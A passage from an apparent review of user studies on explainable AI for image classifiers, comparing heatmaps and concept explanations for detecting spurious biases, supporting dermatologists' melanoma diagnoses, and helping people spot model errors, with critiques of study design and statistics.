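The difference between concepts and the grid was highly significant (p < 0.001), while the difference between counterfactuals and the grid could easily be due to chance (p = 0.441). Colin and colleagues summarise the study as finding that none of the explanations were useful, which slightly understates the value of counterfactuals. The network ought to use the legs, so someone searching for a bias cares more about colour. With counterfactuals, 82 per cent of people spotted the colour bias, compared with 59 per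 cent with the grid. This difference was significant, but the researchers had not preregistered the tests for single attributes.

Counterfactuals also led more people to wrongly call the background relevant, because the altered pictures changed the background very slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour. In their written answers, 21 people reported noticing the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

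### Why the concepts misled people

Guessing would give a score of about 50 per cent, so people who scored 32 per cent had learned something false. One cause was that the attributes overlapped, since highlighting the animal highlights its colour, shape and posture all at once. One participant wrote that the highlighting "could be because of color, shape or rotation".

The highlighting was also too broad to single out the legs. The concepts came from a layer that divides the picture into an 8-by-8 grid, and participants often saw the whole animal highlighted. One person reasoned that if the legs mattered, the system would have highlighted only the legs and the nearby part of the spine. This reasoning was sensible but led to the wrong answer. Thirty-eight participants expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently.

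Finally, the concepts correlated only weakly with the network's class score. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so even the strongest accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation. The examples for one concept could therefore include both animals. Whichever display they saw, many people expected every picture to fit a rule, and most of those who did missed the colour bias.

These causes explain why people overlooked relevant attributes, but they are a weaker explanation for why 81 per cent of the concept group thought the background was relevant. At least some of the concepts highlighted the animal and left out the background.

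No group in this study saw attribution maps, so the results can't show whether they reveal biases better than concepts do. Sixt and colleagues left the maps out because they expected them to fail for the same reason: a heatmap over the animal can't separate its colour from its shape. The study also didn't test CRAFT, which ranks concepts by how much they affect the output. This ranking might have removed some of the irrelevant concepts, but CRAFT requires non-negative activations and so could not have run on this network without changes.

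The contrast with the husky results probably has more to do with the biases than with the particular concept methods. Snow occupies its own region of the picture, so example crops can show it directly. Colour is a property of another object, so to isolate it, a concept would need examples that share a colour but differ in shape and posture.

The tasks also differed. Participants in the husky study could do well by learning one rule, whereas those in the Two4Two study had to judge five attributes separately. If people had instead predicted the network's answers for random Two4Two pictures, they could have scored very well by looking only at the legs, without ever noticing the colour bias.

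Careful studies of this kind are also expensive. Sixt and colleagues estimate that testing one new display against the grid would cost about £1,400, compared with $50 for one method and scenario in the benchmark by Colin and colleagues.

### When nobody suspects the bias

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help an engineer discover that a network relies on a spurious signal she doesn't know about. For example, a network that detects arthritis in X-rays might rely on a tag that one hospital prints on its images.

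They worked with X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. For each task, they trained networks on data in which one class carried an artificial signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, every child in the "pre-puberty" class had the tag. To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they calculated a spurious score:

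$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here *x + c* is the image *x* with the signal *c* added, and *j* is the class that carried the signal in training. Suppose the network assigns 100 X-rays to other classes. If adding the tag changes its prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The normal networks matter because an explanation that always indicates bias would appear to perform very well in a test with only biased models.

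The researchers compared attribution maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely the maps for images with a tag resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that lets only positive signals flow back through the network.

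| Method | Hands: network uses tag | Hands: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag both when the network used it and when the network ignored it. For the dogs, plain gradient maps of the normal networks were closer to the ideal "tag" map than those of the biased networks. A bright tag in such a map would give an engineer little reason to believe that the network relied on it. This is the study's most damaging result for attribution, because it affects people who already suspect the tag as well as those who don't.

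None of the maps showed the blurred background reliably. When the network relied on the blur, similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks. A blur has no outline, and a viewer who sees a highlighted background still has to work out that the network relied on its sharpness.

To imitate an engineer who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from biased and normal networks on images without it. They conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. Yet for three of the four methods, similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by their own rule, so the two networks' maps did look different. An engineer usually couldn't use that difference, because she has no normal network to compare with. And if none of the images she inspects has a tag, no map can highlight it.

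The concept-based method TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts explicitly, but it did poorly on the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. When the researchers tested only medically meaningful concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of biased and normal networks were too similar to tell apart, so TCAV would not have revealed the hospital tags to an engineer who hadn't thought to test for them.

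ACE doesn't need such a guess, but it can only find what its segmentation algorithm isolates. When Adebayo and colleagues checked the segmentation, it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur. The study did not include CRAFT, which works without segmentation.

The third type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on one prediction, meaning how much the model's error on that prediction would change if a training image were given more weight. For an X-ray with a tag, a biased network's most influential training images also tended to have tags. But to detect the bias this way, someone has to choose an X-ray with a tag and then notice what the training images have in common.

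### Whether people reject the biased model

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each one for use. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals and said nothing to the others. People saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

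| Explanation | No warning: normal model | No warning: biased model | Warning: normal model | Warning: biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A useful explanation should lower people's rating of the biased model without changing their rating of the normal one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led people to reject the biased model conclusively without a warning, and that only TCAV did with one. A median rating of 3 is neutral, so it does not count as a rejection.

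The same figures also support a reading more favorable to the explanations. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the biased model a point lower than the normal one. The paper marks these lower ratings as statistically significant. So the explanations seem to have made people somewhat warier of the biased model. People who saw influential training images rated everything a 3, which looks more like general caution.

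Median ratings on a five-point scale are a coarse measure, though. Among people who had received a warning but no explanation, the biased model had a higher median than the normal one. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so a recommendation rating of 4 may come from someone who missed the bias or from someone who saw it and didn't mind.

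*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, stating in its subtitle that some of these explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation on how well it can reveal an unknown signal. Such a score can show that an explanation contains information about the bias, but it takes a study with participants to find out whether people notice that information.

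### Confirming a bias and discovering one

Differences in what participants already suspected explain much of the disagreement between these studies. To confirm a suspected bias, a person can collect images that contain the feature, such as hospital tags, and look at the explanations for the class that the feature might favour. To discover an unknown bias, a person has to choose images without knowing which ones matter, notice something odd, and recognise it as a possible cause.

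The husky study falls in between. Nobody told the participants about the snow, but it was easy to see, and half of the pictures showed mistakes that it could explain. An engineer inspecting a network that is right 95 per cent of the time would see far fewer such clues. Sixt and colleagues revealed even more by listing the five attributes, so their participants only had to decide whether colour mattered, not think of it themselves. Good results in either study show that people can identify a bias when they are shown the evidence, which is easier than finding one in a large collection of ordinary images.

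A stricter test of discovery would give people a model without saying whether it has a bias and ask them to describe anything suspicious in their own words. The planted feature would appear as rarely as it does in real data, and people could choose which images to inspect. Some participants would receive an unbiased model, so the researchers could count false alarms. Automatic concept discovery might have an advantage over attribution maps in such a test, because it searches many images and groups similar ones, while a person with heatmaps has to go through them one by one. The experiments described here don't show whether this advantage exists.

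### Noticing a bias and objecting to it

Recent studies suggest that seeing evidence of bias doesn't always change people's opinion of an AI. In Müller and Klausing's railway study, people's ratings of the AI hardly changed when concept images suggested that it relied on the background, though some people may not have noticed.

The design of a chart can affect how well people understand it and, to a lesser extent, how critically they judge the model it explains. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explain biased models. Some versions explicitly marked the model's output and the direction and size of each feature's effect. These marks improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, increased perceived bias by 0.22, and reduced trust in the model by 0.26.

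Some papers claim that a method can reveal bias but do not test this with people. *DEXTER* (2025) presents a method that explains image classifiers with generated pictures and text. In one example, none of the five most important features for the class "dog sled" included a sled, which a developer would want to know. But the 100 online workers in its user study judged how well the pictures matched the regions the classifier attended to, and did not have to find a bias. A better study would ask them what the classifier relies on and then, separately, whether that is a reason not to use it.

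## Testing for inspection in expert domains

Almost anyone can see that snow is a bad reason to classify an animal as a wolf, but far fewer people can judge whether a pattern of veins is a good reason to assign a leaf to the birch family. In a specialist field, the person inspecting a classifier may be a lay person who is less accurate than the classifier, or an expert who wants to check its classifications. These cases need separate tests because a lay person has to learn the model's strategy from scratch, while an expert already has a strategy and must decide when to follow the model instead.

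The leaves scenario tests only whether lay people can learn the strategy. Finding out whether explanations help experts check or use a model requires studies with experts, and most of these studies come from medicine.

### Learning to tell leaves apart

Colin and colleagues took the task from palaeobotany, where identifying plants from their leaves is a real problem. They picked two plant families, Betulaceae (birches and their relatives) and Celastraceae (spindle trees and their relatives), because leaf shape doesn't separate them, so participants had to find less obvious features. The classifier seems to rely on the veins or the margin (the edge of the leaf).

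The 240 online workers who passed the screening were not botanists. The table shows how often each group predicted the classifier's answer, along with the groups that Fel and colleagues added later.

| Explanation | After 5 images | After 10 images | After 15 images | Average | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% | 75.2% | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient ("Saliency") | 83.2% | 88.7% | 82.4% | 84.8% | 1.13 |
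| SmoothGrad | 83.0% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 1.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.5% | 82.5% | 85.3% | 83.4% | 1.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 81.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 1.10 |
| Occlusion | 78.8% | 86.1% | 82.9% | 82.6% | 1.10 |
| Gradient × Input | 76.5% | 82.9% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 1.05 |
| ACE | 79.8% | 73.8% | 82.1% | 78.6% | 1.05 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 78.8% | 85.5% | 89.4% | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Full CRAFT | 86.2% | 86.6% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 1.15 |

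Three attribution methods were significantly better than no explanation: the plain gradient (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03). The effect was modest. Differences between the eight original groups accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 9 per cent for the huskies and wolves.

People also learned a good deal without any maps. The plain gradient group was 13.1 points ahead of the baseline group after five images but only 3.8 points ahead after fifteen, mostly because the baseline group improved by 8.5 points. The SmoothGrad group kept a lead of 7.7 points.

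CRAFT has the highest Utility in the table, at 1.15, but participants who used it averaged 86.1 per cent accuracy, only 1.3 points more than those who used the plain gradient (84.8 per cent). Each person judged 21 images, so the difference is about a quarter of one image, which is too small to rank the two methods with groups of this size. ACE helped participants little, and they scored below the baseline in the second session.

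The scores are decent evidence that heatmaps can help lay people learn an unfamiliar strategy. But participants only had to predict the classifier's answers, not identify leaves correctly, so they could score well by learning a rule that a botanist would reject.

### Why plain gradients worked on leaves

The plain gradient map was among the least useful methods for the huskies, with a Utility of 1.06, but among the best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that feature size explains the difference. The map breaks a large area such as snow into specks, but veins and leaf margins are already thin, so there is less to break up.

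The SmoothGrad results fit this account, since averaging away the specks raised accuracy from 65.6 to 74.0 per cent for the huskies but made almost no difference for the leaves. Grad-CAM and occlusion, the best attribution methods for the huskies, mark patches much larger than a vein. The researchers think participants needed more time to find the relevant feature in such maps.

The second half of the hypothesis has weaker support. The occlusion group did start slowly, but the Grad-CAM group began close to the plain gradient group and then barely improved, which doesn't look like slow learning. Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient by 16.9 points for the huskies but lost to it by only 2.2 points for the leaves. These results suggest that specks are a serious problem when the feature is large, but they provide little evidence about whether a coarse map is a problem when the feature is small.

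The scenarios also differ in their photographs and in what participants already knew. A cleaner test would use the same leaf photographs for two classifiers, one trained to rely on the background and the other on the veins. Until someone does this, a person inspecting an unfamiliar model would be better off looking at both a fine map and a coarse one, since they can't know the size of the feature in advance.

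### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

An expert can check whether a highlighted region contains a known sign of disease, but finding one can mislead them about what the classifier used. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) describes a heatmap that marks the lower left of a skin lesion. Dermatologists who find a suspicious feature there will assume that the classifier used it, but the classifier may have used something else in the same region, such as a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark.

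Concepts could remove some of this ambiguity by naming the feature, such as dead tissue or a dividing cell in pathology. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that somebody has to prepare the concept labels, but clinicians can then check the explanations directly. Heatmaps don't need these labels, which may be why they are common. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen used image-based explanations, and eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

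Chanda and colleagues built a classifier that names and locates features. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles). They knew the correct diagnosis, chose features that supported it, such as "grey patterns", from a fixed list, and marked where each one was. The classifier learned to detect these features, and it diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. Its training also penalised differences between its Grad-CAM maps and the regions the dermatologists marked.

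For each lesion, a clinician sees the diagnosis, the names of the detected features and an outline around each one. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists advising them complained that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion. This method builds a classifier that produces its own explanations in familiar terms, whereas CRAFT explains an existing classifier.

The study had 116 participants, all dermatologists except one specialist nurse. They diagnosed the same 15 images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. In the first round they worked alone, in the second they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they saw the diagnosis with its explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for melanomas and the accuracy for nevi, so a participant can't score well by always choosing the more common diagnosis.

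| | No AI | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, 1 to 10 | | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis, 1 to 10 | | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The middle column separates the effect of the AI's diagnosis from the effect of the explanation. The diagnosis raised accuracy by 6.1 points, and the explanation added only 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Comparing only the first and last rounds would have shown a gain of 7 points, which the researchers might have credited to the explanations.

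Confidence and trust did rise significantly. The paper reports increases of 12 and 18 per cent, but its averages for cases where the AI was certain and uncertain, which the table combines, imply rises of only about 3.5 per cent. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which gives rises more weight than equal falls: a change from 2 to 4 counts as 100 per cent, and a change from 4 to 2 as minus 50. The effect on trust is probably real but much smaller than reported.

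This added trust did not depend on how certain the AI was. Clinicians' average trust was 6.95 when the explanation cited "strong evidence" of a feature and 6.96 when it cited only "some evidence". A clinician who used the explanations to check the AI should have trusted the uncertain diagnoses less.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from the explanations, though the correlation was weak (0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate when the AI gave only a diagnosis, and their accuracy dropped the most when it also gave explanations. It makes sense that people benefit more from feature names they already know how to use.

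The comparison has two limitations. The explanations always came last, after participants had seen each lesion twice and practised with the list of features in the first round. This experience might have helped them in the third round, although the gain was small anyway. Names and outlines also always appeared together, and nobody saw an ordinary heatmap, so the study can't separate the value of concepts from the value of locations.

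### A small gain in the second study

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. Dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The results cover 76 participants, although the group sizes in the methods section add up to 75. Balanced accuracy was 79.9 per cent with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7 per cent when the dermatologists also saw explanations (p = 0.013).

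A gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image for a dermatologist with 16 images. Thirty-four people improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 77.8 to 81.0 per cent among the 51 who took part through a webcam. It also rose among the 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker on site, from 84.0 to 86.3 per cent, but that increase was not significant.

The researchers offer several reasons why this study found an effect and the first one didn't. Participants only had to make a diagnosis, without also rating their confidence and trust. The classifier was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5 per cent compared with 81 per cent in the first study. It also displayed only its most confident explanation, so there was less to read and the explanation was more likely to be correct. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, any of the differences could be responsible.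 As in the first study, the round with explanations came second, with at least two weeks between rounds, and part of the gain may be due to seeing the same lesions again.

The eye tracker measured fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. With explanations, dermatologists averaged 16.7 fixations per image when they agreed with the AI and 22.7 when they disagreed. Without explanations, the figures were 14.2 and 19.6. They evidently looked harder when they disagreed, with or without explanations. The link between experience and benefit found in the first study did not appear in this one, perhaps because this study measured years in the profession instead of how often someone used dermoscopy.

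### Letting experts correct the concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts chosen by people, then uses those predictions to produce its answer. A user can therefore change a concept and see whether the answer changes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such a model with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten images with the model's help. The model predicted 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed seven of the ten images correctly.

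All participants saw the concepts and could adjust them with sliders. The group that also saw saliency maps for the concepts had an accuracy of 81.7 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for the other group. Similarly, in the CRAFT result for the huskies, showing locations made concepts more useful. But with about six people in each group, the difference was not significant even on a one-sided test (p = 0.09). No expert worked with the model's diagnosis alone, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped.

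The experts agreed with the model's diagnosis 82 per cent of the time when they didn't move a slider, and with its initial diagnosis 66 per cent of the time when they did. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped people adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy of 70 per cent, and that people who didn't use them trusted the model too much. It is at least as likely that people used the sliders in cases where they already doubted the diagnosis.

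The experts' corrections often made the concepts more accurate but generally did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 adjustments changed the diagnosis. A model can therefore identify the same features in a picture as an expert and still weight them very differently. The sliders can reveal this difference, which a list of correct concepts would hide.

The same paper includes a study with lay people that did have an AI-only condition. The 104 participants played blackjack with advice from either an accurate or a less accurate model. With the accurate model, players chose the best move 84.6 per cent of the time when they saw only its advice and 91.0 per cent when they also saw concepts, such as the value of their hand. With the less accurate model, the figures were 78.1 and 81.4 per cent. The combined difference was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Adding sliders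 did not significantly improve results further. Blackjack has a known best strategy and the concepts are the numbers needed to apply it, so this result may not carry over to skin lesions.

### Comparison groups and wrong answers

A test with experts needs at least three conditions to measure the effect of explanations: experts working alone, experts with the model's answer, and experts with the answer and an explanation. To compare concepts with attribution maps, the test needs a separate version of the third condition for each type of explanation.

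| Condition | Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | | |
| Model's answer | Expert alone | Value of the answer |
| Answer and attribution map | Model's answer | Value of the map |
| Answer and concepts | Model's answer | Value of the concepts |
| Answer, concepts and their locations | Answer and concepts | Value of locating the concepts |

Even with these conditions, accuracy may rise only because experts follow the model more often, as may have happened in the food study by Buçinca and colleagues. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the model is right in a share *q* of cases. If experts agree with it in a share $a_R$ of the cases it gets right and $a_W$ of the cases it gets wrong, their accuracy is:

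$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

Now suppose that an explanation raises both kinds of agreement by the same amount, δ. Accuracy then changes by:

$$q\,\delta - (1-q)\,\delta = (2q-1)\,\delta$$

If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and experts agree with it 10 points more often, whether its advice is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 6 points even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. An explanation that helps experts check the model should raise their agreement when it is right ($a_R$), lower their agreement when it is wrong ($a_W$), or both. If $a_W$ rises, the explanation is causing overreliance, meaning that people follow the model when they shouldn't.

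In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points. If the AI was right in about 81 per cent of cases, as on its test set, the formula implies that agreement with its correct diagnoses rose by only about 2 points, from 80 to 82 per cent. This is the wrong pattern for a tool meant to help people catch errors. However, the confidence interval for the 4.8-point increase runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

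The interval is wide partly because each clinician saw only about three wrong diagnoses. Researchers can include more errors than the model would normally make, report $a_R$ and $a_W$ separately, and use the model's real *q* in the formula to estimate accuracy in ordinary use. The estimate is reliable only if experts behave the same way when errors are more common. Someone who notices many mistakes will probably become more cautious, so the share of errors shouldn't be too high.

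Another approach is to vary the model's quality. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a think-aloud study, developed with radiologists, that compared interfaces for a good and a poor model, each with and without explanations. A good explanation should make people rely less on the poor model without making them rely less on the good one.

Ratings alone can't answer this question. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated explanations on understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. They preferred a written report with a box around the relevant region of the image. Yet half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. Telling whether the explanations contributed to this would require measuring how many physicians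 trust the same false diagnoses without explanations.

### Vocabulary and prior beliefs

Experts don't all use the same concepts. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) reports a small test in which three pathologists independently picked the five most significant concepts for the same tissue images, and their choices varied considerably. In the first melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues found that two clinicians' lists of features for the same lesion overlapped by an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the 0.27 between the clinicians and the AI. An explanation may therefore differ from one expert's reasoning no more than another expert's reasoning does.

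A concept list can also reflect one annotator's habits. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had marked most of the nevi as "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. This became the AI's most common explanation for a nevus, and many participants disagreed with it. Before the main study, researchers should show the concepts to several experts who didn't help choose them and ask what each one means and whether it matters.

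Prior beliefs also affect trust. When clinicians and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians trusted the AI more if the features it cited overlapped with their own (correlation 0.23). This is reasonable if shared reasons are a sign of a correct diagnosis, but it can also lead people to accept a wrong diagnosis because the explanation sounds familiar. To distinguish these cases, researchers can record each expert's diagnosis and reasons before showing the AI's answer, then count how often the explanation leads experts to correct a wrong diagnosis and how often it leads them to abandon a right one.

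Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that training their classifier to give human-like explanations in a familiar vocabulary reduced its potential to find patterns that people don't notice. Such a system suits a dermatologist who wants to check a diagnosis, but it is a poor choice for discovering a new sign of melanoma. A method like CRAFT could in principle show a pattern that has no medical name. A fair test would let experts describe the pattern in their own words and wouldn't penalize them for failing to match a predefined list.

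### Small groups of experts

Specialists are hard to recruit. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier study with ten radiologists on explanations for detecting prostate lesions. A study this small can show that an interface is confusing, but it will usually miss a small effect on accuracy.

In the eye-tracking study by Chanda and colleagues, the average gain was 0.29 standard deviations of the individual changes. A study in which each person tries both conditions needs about 95 experts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size with the usual two-sided test. With the 25 people in the on-site group, the chance was under one in three, so the group's non-significant result is little evidence either way about whether explanations help.

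Using separate groups for each condition, as in the benchmark by Colin and colleagues, would need far more people. It makes more sense for each expert to work under every condition, with different cases in each. One radiologist might see cases 1 to 20 with only the model's answer and cases 21 to 40 with concepts, while another sees cases 1 to 20 with concepts and cases 21 to 40 with only the answer. Half of the experts should start with each condition. This design cancels out much of the effect of ability, practice and case difficulty, and nobody has to diagnose the same image twice. Experts who have seen the concepts may still remember them when working without them, so there should be a break between conditions.

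The three dermatology experiments measured how well clinicians worked with the model, which is what matters most in a clinic, but not how well they understood it. None asked clinicians to predict the classifier's diagnosis for a new lesion. Researchers could add a short prediction test at the end, with new lesions and no explanations. Unlike a trust rating, this would show whether clinicians had learned enough about the classifier's weaknesses to foresee which lesions it will misjudge.

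## Testing for failure analysis

To understand a classifier's failures, a person may need to predict which lesions it will misjudge, but also to notice that an answer is wrong, predict which wrong answer the model will give, or find out why it gave that answer. These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. When ResNet50 labels an astronaut "shovel", anyone can see the mistake, but few people could have predicted that label from the photograph. Finding the cause requires connecting the legs of the spacesuit with ski pants.

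Studies of noticing and predicting errors have mostly used heatmaps, while studies of repairing them have mostly used concepts. The fox scenario in the benchmark by Colin and colleagues is unusual because researchers have tested both kinds of explanation on the same errors.

### Noticing that an answer is wrong

Kim and colleagues tested this in HIVE, with 50 online workers for each combination of method and task. In one task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for a single prediction, but not the predicted class's name, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The study covered Grad-CAM, the two prototype methods, and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small image regions and so produces its own heatmap.

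| Photographs and method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 points |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 points |

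People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The study had no group that judged predictions without explanations, because the researchers reasoned that such a group would have nothing to go on. But that group would have shown how often people answer "correct" when they have no evidence. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much the explanations persuaded people and how much people simply tend to agree.

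The main task in HIVE asks people to pick the correct prediction out of four, so they cannot simply agree with the model. With Grad-CAM on birds, people chose correctly in 71.2 per cent of cases when the model was right but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. When asked which of the four classes the model had chosen, they identified it in 53.6 per cent of the cases where the model was wrong. The maps therefore helped people identify the model's answer more than judge whether it was correct.

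Concepts may do better here, at least with text. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer, and others also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. A fourth group could also change the concepts and see the answer update. Each person judged ten items, two of which the model got wrong.

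People who saw the concepts but could not change them were right on 68 per cent of the emails that the model misjudged, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests). No comparison between groups was significant for the misjudged birds. The email result is promising, but the misjudged emails came from a pool of only six, so a few unusual ones could have strongly affected the result.

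People who could change the concepts mostly changed those the model had detected wrongly. On the birds, they changed 33 per cent of wrong concepts and 5 per cent of right ones. Similarly, among the blackjack players studied by Furby and colleagues, 65.4 per cent of all changes came from people with the less accurate model. But noticing a wrong concept did not always lead to a better decision. Accuracy on the emails was about the same whether or not people had changed a concept (82 and 83 per cent), while on the birds it was 88 per cent with a change and 79 per cent without. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did, and those who did may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues did not test heatmaps, so their results can't show whether heatmaps would have exposed the same errors.

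*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) provides a useful way of scoring such studies. In its study, 32 people checked a model's verdicts on photographs of products. An explanation counts as effective if a person finds it helpful and correctly judges whether the verdict is right, and as misleading if the person finds it helpful but judges wrongly. The paper's own concept-based method had the lowest share of misleading explanations, at 3.1 per cent. However, all the methods compared came with explanations, and people may have spotted many of the defects without them.

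### Predicting the wrong label

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told participants about the model's error, so they did not have to notice it themselves. Online workers saw an ImageNet photograph with its correct label and were told that an algorithm had mislabeled it. They then had to pick the algorithm's label from five options, the other four chosen at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some workers also saw five attribution maps: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from a method that searches for the smallest part of the image that keeps the model's output stable.

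The maps made people worse at the task. In one experiment, accuracy was 73 per cent with maps and 81 per cent without. The two conditions used different photographs, though, and most workers took part in both. A stricter experiment used the same 200 photographs for two separate sets of workers, and accuracy was 63 per cent with maps and 73 per cent without. Shen and Huang had also sorted the photographs by the probable source of the error:

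| Probable source of the error | Photographs | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| The model named another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| Two classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The model relied on the scene or background | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The "correct" label was itself doubtful | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Similar-looking classes account for nearly all of the overall loss because they make up more than half of the photographs and show one of the largest drops. Errors caused by the background show an equally large drop, although heatmaps helped people find a background bias in the husky scenario. The most likely reason for the difference is that participants in the husky scenario saw the same cause in many photographs, while these workers faced a different error each time and had no chance to learn a pattern.

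The design limits what the result shows about understanding in two ways. First, random options make the task easy for anyone with common sense. If the photograph shows a fox and the options include another kind of fox, a bus and a kettle, people can pick the answer without knowing how the model works. This may be why people without maps scored so far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Second, people saw all five maps together. One good map might have done less harm, because the five may have interfered with one another, as Shen and Huang acknowledge.

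The statistical test in the stricter experiment compared photographs, so it did not account for differences between the 42 workers with maps and the 63 without. Part of the gap could have arisen because the workers with maps were less skilled at the task. This is less of a concern in the looser experiment, where the two groups overlapped and the result was similar. The finding that these maps didn't help is therefore fairly secure, but the exact size of the harm is uncertain.

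### Kit foxes and red foxes

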